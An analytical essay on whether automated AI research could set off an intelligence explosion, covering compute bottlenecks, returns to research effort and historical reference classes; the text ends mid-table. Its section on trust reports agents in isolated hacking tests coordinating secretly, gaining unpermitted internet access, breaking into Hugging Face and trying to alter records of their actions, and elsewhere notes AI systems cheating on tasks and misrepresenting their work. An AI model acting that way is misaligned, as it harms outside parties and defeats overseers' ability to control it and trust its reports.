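By November, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a speed-up of about 12 times, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The pace of progress could still have only doubled, because progress requires more than labour.

Models improve partly because companies use more computing power to train them and partly because researchers find better software, meaning better algorithms and training methods. Let w be the share of past progress that came from software. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, the overall pace doubles when software progress speeds up by a factor m, where

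w·m + (1 − w) = 2, so m = 1 + 1/w

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and chips for experiments matter equally and that the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 1. If the supply of chips grows no faster than before, the labour required would then rise with the square of the speed-up in software progress. Cotra puts that speed-up at roughly 2 to 3 times, which would take four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about 10.

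The result depends heavily on both assumptions. The table shows how many times faster researchers would have to work to double overall progress. It doesn't account for easy ideas running out.

| Share of past progress from software | Labour's weight is ⅔ | Labour's weight is ½ | Labour's weight is ⅓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 5 | 9 | 27 |
| ⅔ | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| ⅘ | 3 | 5 | 11 |

Both assumptions are uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists among the biggest unknowns how fast algorithms improve inside the laboratories and how the laboratories divide their spending. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast. In the table, that figure appears only where software produced most of the past progress or labour matters more than chips. Anthropic had earlier put the required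 speed-up at about ten times what it was then observing, which Redwood Research takes to mean about 40-fold.

OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" and expects that it may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. In August 2026 its researchers ran more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but its supply of chips had also grown significantly, so the increase can't be credited entirely to agents. If Anthropic's staff work 12 times as fast, and four fifths of past progress came from software, then a doubled pace of progress implies that labour has a weight of only about a third in software progress, and that chips for experiments account for the rest. The 12-fold speedup is the staff's own estimate, so this calculation shows only that the figures are consistent with a large role for chips.

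An interruption at OpenAI gives more direct evidence that researchers are not short of ideas to test. On 7 August 2026 the company restricted its Astra model to more secure research systems, because early tests suggested that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week the number of chips assigned to experiments with models of that class fell by 59 per cent. Researchers offset about 85 per cent of that fall by moving chips to other models. If they had run out of things to test, they would have left those chips idle. Anthropic also reports that its staff now produce far more ideas than the company can pursue.

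METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop further acceleration over the next year. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks. Even if research keeps accelerating, a shortage of chips could make it slower than it would otherwise be. Models of compute limits differ on how severe the shortage could become.

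### Research judgement

Researchers who choose their experiments well need fewer chips. In some situations AI systems already predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work, according to Chan and colleagues.

Anthropic tested models' judgement on 129 moments from early 2026 when one of its researchers had followed an unhelpful direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another model, which knew how the session had ended, judged the answers. Opus 4.5 beat the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview 64 per cent. This sample favours the models, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had made a mistake. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. Researchers could therefore gain a lot from asking a model for a second opinion,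 but would do worse by always following it.

AI has advanced furthest where a person sets the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

In another project, agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent a week on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. But the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Predicting which small-scale results will hold at large scale takes judgement, and testing those predictions takes an expensive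 training run.

There is little evidence about AI's role in choosing research questions. OpenAI's agents use few of their words for high-level planning, but a decision about what to study next may take only a sentence. Anthropic argues that a lack of judgement here would not slow progress much, because breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart, and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That describes recent years fairly well, but someone still has to decide what to scale up. When each experiment takes weeks on a large cluster, a poor choice wastes that time however quickly agents can write the code.

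### Faults that agents can't fix

OpenAI's researchers used to rely on colleagues to help fix broken experiments. Several teams held regular sessions for this, but attendance fell during 2026 as researchers turned to agents, and one team ended its sessions. At Anthropic, an upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude took about two hours to find the setting responsible, a task that would normally take two or three days.

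People still have to debug the harder faults. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6, OpenAI's leading model, fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Such faults may limit progress out of proportion to their number, because a single unexplained one can delay a large training run and everyone waiting for it.

It is hard to say how common such failures are. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but another copy of Claude judged the results. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do in real research. For tasks that agents complete 80 per cent of the time, benchmark scores imply a length 33 times what agents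 managed in OpenAI's own work and 41 times what they managed in Google's.

Part of that gap may come from the choice of tasks. As agents improve, researchers give them harder and vaguer work, which can keep the success rate down. But the gap still affects the pace of research. An agent that completes half its tasks alone saves its supervisor less than half the work, because someone has to check which tasks succeeded.

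### Checking the work

Anthropic says that human code review has become a new bottleneck, and cites Amdahl's law to explain why. Ordinary software firms have had the same experience. Anthropic now has an AI reviewer read every proposed change. This is a useful second check, but the company estimates that it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai failures, all of which its engineers had missed.

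Code review may become less of a problem as AI-written code improves. Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Research results are harder to check than code, because an experiment can run without errors and still give a misleading result. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done. If a team bases its next ten experiments on a false result, it wastes computing power as well as time.

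### Trust in the strongest models

Fear that agents will cause harm has already interrupted research. In summer 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete hacking tests in isolation from each other. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated over an improvised message board, obtained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to alter the records of what they had done.

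OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it had also shut down a service used for training, which it later restored with much tighter restrictions. OpenAI reports that the compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. Some research continued throughout, and most of the Astra experiments in those weeks tested the new safeguards.

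The company has since begun to require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It acknowledges that more capable systems can become harder to monitor and that safety work may not keep pace with them. It says it will slow or stop developing or releasing any system it can't adequately safeguard. Anthropic's position depends more on its competitors. It expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it, but argues that a pause by one company alone would accomplish much less.

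If a company withholds its best model from the public, customers get the benefits later, but its researchers can still use the model to build the next one. Outsiders who judge progress by public models would see a slowdown that had not happened inside the company. Restricting internal use slows research directly, because researchers have to go back to weaker models or check more of the work. This effect may still be smaller than it looks, because researchers can move their chips to other models, as OpenAI's did in August.

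### Which limits did people expect?

Forecasters expected a shortage of chips for experiments. An August 2025 paper cited by Chan and colleagues discussed whether compute would prevent runaway progress, well before AI wrote most of Anthropic's code. The shortage isn't strictly a hidden bottleneck, because researchers were already competing for chips when they wrote code by hand. Research judgement was another obvious candidate for a bottleneck. Anthropic still says people have the advantage there for now, although models are improving on its own tests.

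Human review is a clearer example of a hidden bottleneck. Engineers at Anthropic had always read each other's code, but this became a limit only when agents started to write so much of it. The backlog of promising ideas also grew after agents made it easy to try things out. Debugging was a partly hidden bottleneck, because everyone knew that experiments break but it was hard to predict which faults agents would be unable to fix.

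Safety researchers had warned for decades that people might lose control of advanced AI, but they mostly discussed this as a danger, not as something that would take up researchers' time and restrict what they could do with their best tools. Even in September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, Chan and colleagues listed four frictions that could slow an intelligence explosion: diminishing returns, shortages of compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes. They described the incident in detail as a risk, but did not list a company's inability to trust its own models as a friction.

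## Could automated AI research still set off an intelligence explosion?

Chan and colleagues think automated AI research could still set off an intelligence explosion, despite the four frictions they list, because of a feedback loop. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, on the chips it already owns. Those researchers then improve the software further, which enlarges the workforce again.

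The automated research workforce could be huge from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens a day is the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Even if that is ten times too high, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 2 million, while the leading companies employ thousands of people. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than current ones, and it includes chips that now serve customers.

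Adding millions of researchers would speed up research once. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement must add more research capacity than the next improvement needs.

### Returns to research effort

Ideas usually get harder to find as a field advances. Better software makes up for this if the returns to research effort, r, are high enough. Here r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

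Suppose AI researchers take 4.5 months to double the efficiency of their own software, about as long as training efficiency takes to double now. The company can then run twice as many of them.

- If r is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research. Twice as many researchers finish it in the same 4.5 months, so progress stays steady.
- If r is 2, the next doubling takes only 1.4 times as much research. They finish in 3.2 months, and the doubling after that is quicker still.
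- If r is 0.5, the next doubling takes four times as much research. They need nine months, then eighteen, and progress fades.

The table shows the same calculation for values closer to the published estimates, on the assumption that doubling the number of researchers doubles the amount of useful research.

| r | First doubling | Fifth | Tenth | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.5 months | 9 months | 21 months | 9.2 years |
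| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.8 years |
| 1.2 | 4.5 months | 2.8 months | 1.6 months | 2.4 years |
| 1.9 | 4.5 months | 1.2 months | 7 days | 1.3 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. The rows for 0.8 and 1.2 are on opposite sides of the threshold, but telling them apart with any confidence would take a year or two of fully automated research.

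Chan and colleagues take their values of r from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Ho and Whitfill compared growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of published papers, as a proxy for research effort, in three fields of AI. Their central estimates run from about 1.2 to 1.9. For language models the estimate is 1.89, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision it is 1.26, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09. Reinforcement learning has the widest interval, from 0.38 to 2.71. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, cites estimates for other kinds of software that range from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for automated problem solvers. Forethought put the chance that the software loop alone would produce accelerating progress at about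 50 per cent, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

The number of papers is a poor measure of research effort. For example, the Transformer uses a technique inspired by work in computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves that work out. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress for each field, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

More seriously, companies were buying far more chips throughout the period. Some software improvements pay off only in large models, so some of the gains attributed to research may have come from added computing power. If so, r would be lower than these estimates when the stock of chips is fixed. However, most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, and they treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones. Both omissions suggest r could be higher.

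### Ten times faster in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues turn these estimates into a projection. If A is software efficiency, and nothing except the supply of ideas limits research, then

growth rate of A = c · A^(λ − β)

Here c is a constant, λ measures how strongly the pace of discovery responds to the number of researchers, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r is λ/β. Averaging across the three fields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as now, so a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

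The 17-month estimate depends not just on r but on λ and β separately. A λ of 1.40 means twice as many researchers make discoveries 2.6 times as fast, and Ho and Whitfill themselves call values above 1 unrealistic. If r stays the same but λ is 1, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. If λ is 0.5, because researchers often duplicate each other's work, it takes nearly four years. On the other hand, Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, and the sudden arrival of millions of researchers would probably raise that pace at once, so the speed-up could come sooner.

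The formula also can't hold for long, because with the values that Chan and colleagues use, it gives infinite software efficiency about two months after the tenfold speed-up. They accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then. Davidson and Houlden (2025) point out in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that the most extreme scenarios, with thirty years of progress in one year, would require either an efficiency gain of thirty orders of magnitude or a major new approach to AI.

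### Would researchers run out of experiments?

If the number of chips is fixed, the value of extra AI researchers depends on σ, which measures how well their work can substitute for more experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If computing power and researchers are good substitutes, companies should have used far more computing power per researcher as a result.

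The estimate of σ is 2.58. At that value, a large workforce could make up for a shortage of chips, for instance by planning experiments more carefully. If r is also above 1, an intelligence explosion is possible.

But the companies' best models grew at the same time, and researchers may learn little about a much larger model from a test on a small one. Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis using the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. These experiments became more expensive relative to researchers because training runs grew faster than computing got cheaper. Companies kept paying for them anyway, as they would if researchers couldn't do without them. With this input, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing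 without extra experiments.

Both answers are based on the same purchases. If small experiments are as informative as ever, the companies bought many more useful experiments and relied less on people. If useful experiments have to grow with the models, the spending barely kept the number of useful experiments steady. In that case, a software intelligence explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improved, so that even a fixed team of people would make faster and faster progress. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

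Their data don't show which of the two is right. They assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites another estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments used 90 per cent of R&D compute and final training runs only 10 per cent. The two estimates may define research differently. The size of the ratio wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

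Ho and Whitfill consider an intermediate case, in which σ is 1. The strength of the loop is then r multiplied by labour's weight in research. They estimate that this weight is only about a third, based on OpenAI's 2024 budget, which included about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computing. That cuts the language-model estimate from 1.89 to 0.63. For language models to stay above the threshold of 1, labour would need a weight of at least 53 per cent. This correction is a stronger objection to the projection by Chan and colleagues than the width of the original intervals, because it brings every central estimate below 1.

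Even if a shortage of experiments eventually stopped software progress from accelerating, progress might speed up a lot first. Tom Davidson calculates in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that if labour and compute are mildly complementary, with σ at about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights on labour and compute, software progress could at most double in speed.

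In a comment on the same post, Davidson accepts a historical argument that computing power and researchers are mild complements. The ratio between them has changed by orders of magnitude, and neither has yet become a hard limit. He adds that the argument is weaker if only experiments near the size of the best models count, the same assumption that separates Whitfill and Wu's two results.

### Tasks that people still do

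All these calculations assume that AI does all the research. Benjamin Jones works out how much a research field could speed up if people kept some of the tasks. In his main example, machines account for a third of research spending, which is close to the non-labour share in America. He sets σ between tasks at 0.5, based on earlier work covering hundreds of scientific and technical fields, though that work measured how people's contributions combine rather than machines'.

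If AI becomes infinitely good at everything machines do, and takes over a share x of the tasks people do now, research can speed up by at most

1 / [⅔ · (1 − x)]²

| Share of people's tasks that AI takes over | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 80% | 56 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

A tenfold speed-up therefore requires AI to take over slightly more than half of people's tasks, however clever it is. Taking over more tasks than that greatly reduces how good AI has to be. With 60 per cent of the tasks, machines would have to become about a hundred times as productive on average, but with 80 per cent, ten times would be enough.

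Jones expects the largest gains in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design, and smaller gains in fields where experiments dominate, such as drug development. AI research has features of both kinds of field.

His calculation gives the immediate speed-up in a field but leaves out the feedback from better AI to further AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes that feedback and allows for people keeping a shrinking share of the tasks. It separates progress in efficiency, which is how much research a chip can do on tasks that AI already performs, from progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can perform.

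Older models treat both as a larger supply of research labour, which oddly implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The newer model avoids this by giving each kind of progress its own limit.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run AI labour equivalent to another 1,000. If AI learns to do every task but becomes no more efficient, the laboratory has the equivalent of 2,000 researchers at most. If AI instead becomes enormously efficient but can do only half the tasks, people have to do the rest. At the model's central σ of 0.61, total research then can't exceed about six times what the 1,000 people could do alone. If AI could do 90 per cent of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times. Greater capability raises the limit, and greater efficiency supplies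 the labour needed to approach it. An explosion requires both to grow fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

Each kind of progress therefore has its own version of r. The central estimate is 1.07 for efficiency (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). In simulations that varied all the inputs, both values were above 1 in 49 per cent of cases. In another 37 per cent, only the value for capability was above 1, so AI learned new tasks quickly enough but didn't get cheap enough to run.

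The 49 per cent isn't the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out the chips needed for experiments, which may be the most important limit. It also calculates returns by dividing progress by the growth in laboratories' staff alone, although part of that progress came from more computing power. The estimated return of 1.07 is barely high enough for an explosion, so even a small overestimate could put the true figure below the threshold.

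The capability figure rests on the questionable assumption that longer tasks are harder for AI. It combines METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete with the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests. Under these assumptions, AI automates 60 per cent of people's remaining work each time the length of task it can complete doubles, which has recently happened about every four months. But short tasks can also be hard. Deciding which result to trust may take a researcher five minutes and still be among the last tasks to be automated.

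### Waiting and crowding

Training time is another limit. At ten times today's pace, a year's progress takes five weeks, but training a leading model can take three months or more. If every advance had to wait for a new model trained from scratch, each model would have to contain about two and a half years of progress at today's rate to sustain that pace. During each training run, the previous generation of models would still be doing the research.

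A company could use some of its software gains to shorten training runs. By the end of the 17-month projection, software is about 500 times as efficient. The company could give up a factor of ten to cut a three-month run to about nine days and still have a 50-fold gain. Davidson and Houlden include a version of this trade-off in their model. The trade-off slows progress but need not stop it from accelerating.

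Crowding could be harder to avoid. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) objects that the usual models let research go arbitrarily fast if enough researchers join in. But no number of engineers joining a robot factory today could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably several times over.

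AI research also has steps that must happen in order. Extra chips let a company run more experiments at the same time, but they don't always make each experiment finish sooner. A company couldn't avoid the sequence by trying everything at once, because a model with 10 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour) has so many possible combinations of values that storing them all would take a structure vastly larger than the observable universe.

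The researchers also have to avoid duplicating each other's work. Copies of one model tend to have the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But unlike people, copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs immediately. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together.

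After that, the outcome depends on how fast companies improve their tools for dividing and combining work. If those tools improve as fast as the workforce grows, the usual calculation with r still applies. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology as a whole improves, progress still explodes, but later. If they improve just fast enough to sustain ordinary growth, automation raises the pace of progress but doesn't make it keep accelerating. An r above 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an explosion in Trammell's model. Nobody has estimated how fast the tools improve, so the model is a reason for wider uncertainty more than for expecting a slow takeoff.

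### Ways around the limits

The most important reply is that researchers could run experiments on small models. If they could predict from a model a thousandth of the usual size whether a new method would work, they could run a thousand tests with the computing power of one. They can already predict some things this way, such as how a language model's errors will fall as it gets more data and computing power, but it is harder to predict which new methods will keep working at full size. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and validate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites another analysis, which breaks down a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. It attributes a factor of about 2,700 to changes whose benefits grow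 with scale and a factor of only 2.6 to everything else.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a reason not to rely too heavily on that history. Companies were buying more chips every year, so they had little incentive to look for methods that work well without more chips. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers might find such methods. This is untested, and much of the case for a software-only explosion depends on it.

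Making training more efficient has a better record. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. Shorter training runs are therefore a plausible solution to the problem of waiting, but more efficient training is a weak solution to a shortage of large experiments. As Whitfill and Wu point out, better algorithms stretch the computing power for experiments and for training by the same factor. A company that uses the gain to train a more capable model can't run any more tests at the new model's scale than it could previously run at the old model's scale.

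Companies can also keep improving a model after its main training run. This has brought large gains in reasoning models, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far it can go. Such improvements could plausibly keep research moving during a three-month wait, but no one has tested whether they could replace new base models for several rounds.

The broadest reply is that automated AI researchers would work on whatever was holding them back. They could choose better experiments, build tools for coordinating agents, or produce training data when internet data runs short. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that this shortage will come after 2028. AI research suits this approach because an agent can change code, run it and measure the result. Progress in biology would still have to wait for slower and more expensive tests.

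This reply is plausible for problems with a clear score, but automating research on them could also produce what *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls "growth spurts". If the low-level code that runs a model on its chips is half as efficient as it could be, AI might reach the maximum in a week, but the gain can't exceed a factor of two. If training needs two processes and AI can improve only one, the other becomes the bottleneck, and the acceleration stops unless AI learns to improve it too. The paper also describes a narrow acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at optimising algorithms without getting much better at other economically valuable work.

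### What would settle the question

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers a way to check how close the loop is to sustaining itself. Assuming r is 1, progress accelerates by itself if a model that scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

In the spring, Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain after the models had improved by about 16 points, or 9 per cent a point. That is below the threshold, and the true figure is probably lower still, because the staff probably overestimated the gain. By November they were informally reporting a twelvefold gain. A rise from 4 to 12 would meet the threshold only if the models had improved by no more than about seven points between the two estimates. They would have improved by nearly 20 at 28.8 points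 a year, the lower of the two faster rates that Anthropic estimated in the spring. The two staff estimates aren't strictly comparable, but neither is a reason to think that the loop already sustains itself. Each new model could still add more than the last, so the gain per point may be higher for the next model than the average so far.

The most useful figure that laboratories could publish is how they divide research spending between people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. If companies spend efficiently, an input's share of spending shows how strongly research responds to it. The share spent on running AI researchers is especially informative. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites work implying that one extra point on the index has about the same effect as 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. For that increase to produce 15 per cent more research,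 running AI researchers would have to account for at least half of all research spending. If r were 1.9 instead of 1, a share of between roughly a quarter and a half would be enough.

No laboratory publishes this share. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, but it did not give the starting share. A hundredfold rise would bring the share to 5 per cent if it started at 0.05 per cent, or to 50 per cent if it started at 0.5 per cent, so how close the loop is to the threshold depends heavily on the starting share.

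Better data on efficiency would help almost as much. In the simulations behind the 49 per cent figure, knowing how quickly AI gets cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten, partly because outsiders have to infer it from prices and older models.

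Spending and efficiency figures come from a period when chips were becoming more plentiful. To learn what happens when they aren't, Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much progress they make. This would be expensive with people, but a laboratory could use teams of AI agents instead, and could also check whether methods the agents find on small models still work on large ones. It would be much cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

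Trammell proposes a similar test for crowding. A laboratory would give increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and the same amount of time. The results would show at what group size extra agents start to duplicate each other's work. Repeating the test as coordination tools improve would show how quickly that size changes.

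## How much should the three cases change a takeoff forecast?

No laboratory has published results from such experiments, so forecasters have to judge AI research partly by what happened in other fields. In radiology, driving and software, machines became good at the best-known task, but final output changed more slowly than many people had predicted. Anyone who expects AI research to go the same way is using these fields as a reference class, a set of past cases whose outcomes serve as a first estimate for a new one.

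### What the disappointments can show

The argument for this reference class is that well-informed people repeatedly saw a machine do a job's most prominent task and mistook that task for most of the job. Hinton, for example, was nearly right about how well software would read chest X-rays, but wrong that hospitals would stop needing radiologists.

Listing more steps would not have been enough to avoid the mistake, because some steps appear only after partial automation. Nobody spent time reviewing large amounts of AI-written code before AI wrote any, and Waymo's cars could not queue for help at dark traffic lights until the fleet was large. A forecaster can allow for such steps but can't name them all in advance.

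Takeoff forecasters have already missed at least one hidden bottleneck. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over its own development during 2027, and it maintains a mathematical model of when that might happen. In a footnote to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group acknowledges that until recently the model left out the time needed to retrain AI systems with new algorithms, and adds that "there might be similar things we haven't thought of yet." AI researchers know that training takes a long time, so a forecast can miss a step that is obvious to the people who do the work.

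People cite radiology and driving because they disappointed, so the cases are almost no evidence of how common hidden bottlenecks are. Someone looking for three famous disappointments would find them whether hidden bottlenecks spoil 20 per cent of attempts at automation or 80 per cent. The cases do show how hidden bottlenecks arise, and that experts overlook them.

### Where machines met less resistance

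Telephone switching took nearly a century to automate, even though connecting a call is a narrow task. The technology dates from the 1880s, but AT&T, which ran most of the American network, began replacing its operators only in the late 1910s. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, trace the delay to the links between switching and nearly everything else the company did. AT&T had built its business around the operators, so it had to adapt both the business and the machines before they would work together. Even then, automatic switching was worth its cost only in larger markets until the technology improved.

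Once AT&T was ready, it moved faster, mechanising more than half of the American network between 1920 and 1940. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that this eliminated most operators' jobs. Young women who came of age afterwards were as likely to have work as before, because clerical and service jobs grew, but many existing operators ended up in worse-paid jobs or out of work.

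Machine translation met less resistance. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google Translate became an app in 2010, and found that translator employment did worse where more people used the app. According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, the app slowed the profession's growth, and newer tools have had a larger effect. Translators' share of American jobs has fallen by almost 20 per cent from its peak, mostly in the past five years.

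One likely reason is that many readers want only the gist of a text and can use an unchecked machine translation. Employment figures also leave out part of the effect, since people now use machine translation for messages and web pages that they would never have paid a translator for. Still, a fall of a fifth over more than a decade is gradual.

Mathematics has gone much faster. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem around 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important problems (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

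| Headline task | When machines could do it | What had happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting calls | 1880s | Over half of the US network automatic by 1940 |
| Driving a familiar route | 2010 | First driverless rides for the public in 2020 |
| Translating everyday text | About 2010 | Translators' share of US jobs almost 20% below its peak |
| Spotting pneumonia on X-rays | 2017 | Record number of radiology training posts in 2026 |
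| Writing code | About 2025 | About 30% more releases by developers who adopted AI |
| Proving new theorems | 2026 | Hundreds of open problems solved within months |

The rows measure different things, and three were included because machines did well, so an average would mean little. Even two of the supposed successes, telephones and translation, took more than ten years to show large effects. The counterexamples are therefore weak evidence that hidden bottlenecks are rare. They suggest that the delay can range from a few months to several decades, and that it is shortest where the machine's output is the finished product and is easy to check.

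### Forecasts of AI itself

Todd offers recent forecasts about AI as a rival reference class. Over the 18 months to October 2026, nearly everyone underestimated how fast AI would improve. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, were among the furthest off. In April, AI reached a level on METR's test of long tasks that most forecasters had expected it to reach by the end of 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. Yet most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

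This record fits the three cases well. AI improved at headline tasks faster than people expected, while the economy's final output barely moved. So a takeoff forecaster has to decide whether AI research is more like the headline tasks or the final output. A better model is only one input to patient care in a hospital, but it is an AI company's product, so the fast progress in Todd's data already includes whatever bottlenecks the laboratories had. This is a good reason to expect higher pass-through in AI research than in radiology.

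There are other differences too:

- AI companies need no licence to let an agent run an experiment, whereas radiology and driving involve public safety. But programmers rarely need licences either, and most of their extra code still didn't turn into releases.
- Early systems were narrow. CheXNet could read one kind of image, while a current agent can write code, test it and investigate failures. The evidence from software supports this point, because tools that covered more steps raised releases more.
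- AI companies can reorganise quickly. AT&T also controlled its own operations, and operators made up over half of its workforce at one point, so it had plenty of reason to hurry. Still, a laboratory can change its software much faster than AT&T could rebuild telephone exchanges.
- They can direct AI at whatever is slowing them down, as Anthropic did with its AI code reviewer, which helps but doesn't remove the bottleneck.

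These differences are better reasons to expect short delays than to expect none. Software is the closest of the three cases, so a forecaster should give it much more weight than radiology or driving.

### A later start or a lower ceiling

A small hidden bottleneck can greatly reduce a forecast speed-up. Suppose AI does 90 per cent of a laboratory's research work instantly. By Amdahl's law, research then goes 10 times as fast (1/0.10). If automation also creates hidden work equal to 5 per cent of the original time, the speed-up falls to about 6.7 (1/0.15). If the hidden work comes to 10 per cent, which a time study could easily miss, the speed-up falls to 5, half the original forecast.

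Suppose the laboratory has a goal that would have taken ten years to reach without AI. With no hidden work, it reaches that goal in 12 months.

In one version, the laboratory has to spend a year reorganising before AI speeds anything up. It does the first year's worth of a ten-year workload in that time and the other nine years' worth in about 11 months, so it finishes after 23 months. In another version, AI speeds up work at once, but hidden work equal to 10 per cent of the original time never goes away, and the laboratory finishes after 24 months. The finish dates are almost the same, but the next ten years' worth of work takes 12 months in the first version and 24 in the second, because only the first laboratory's delay was temporary.

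Most hidden steps probably fall between these extremes and slow research until someone finds a way round them. The table splits the hidden work into two steps, each taking 5 per cent of the original time, and varies how long it takes to find a way round each one.

| First hidden step clears after | Second clears after | Laboratory reaches its goal after |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden steps | – | 12 months |
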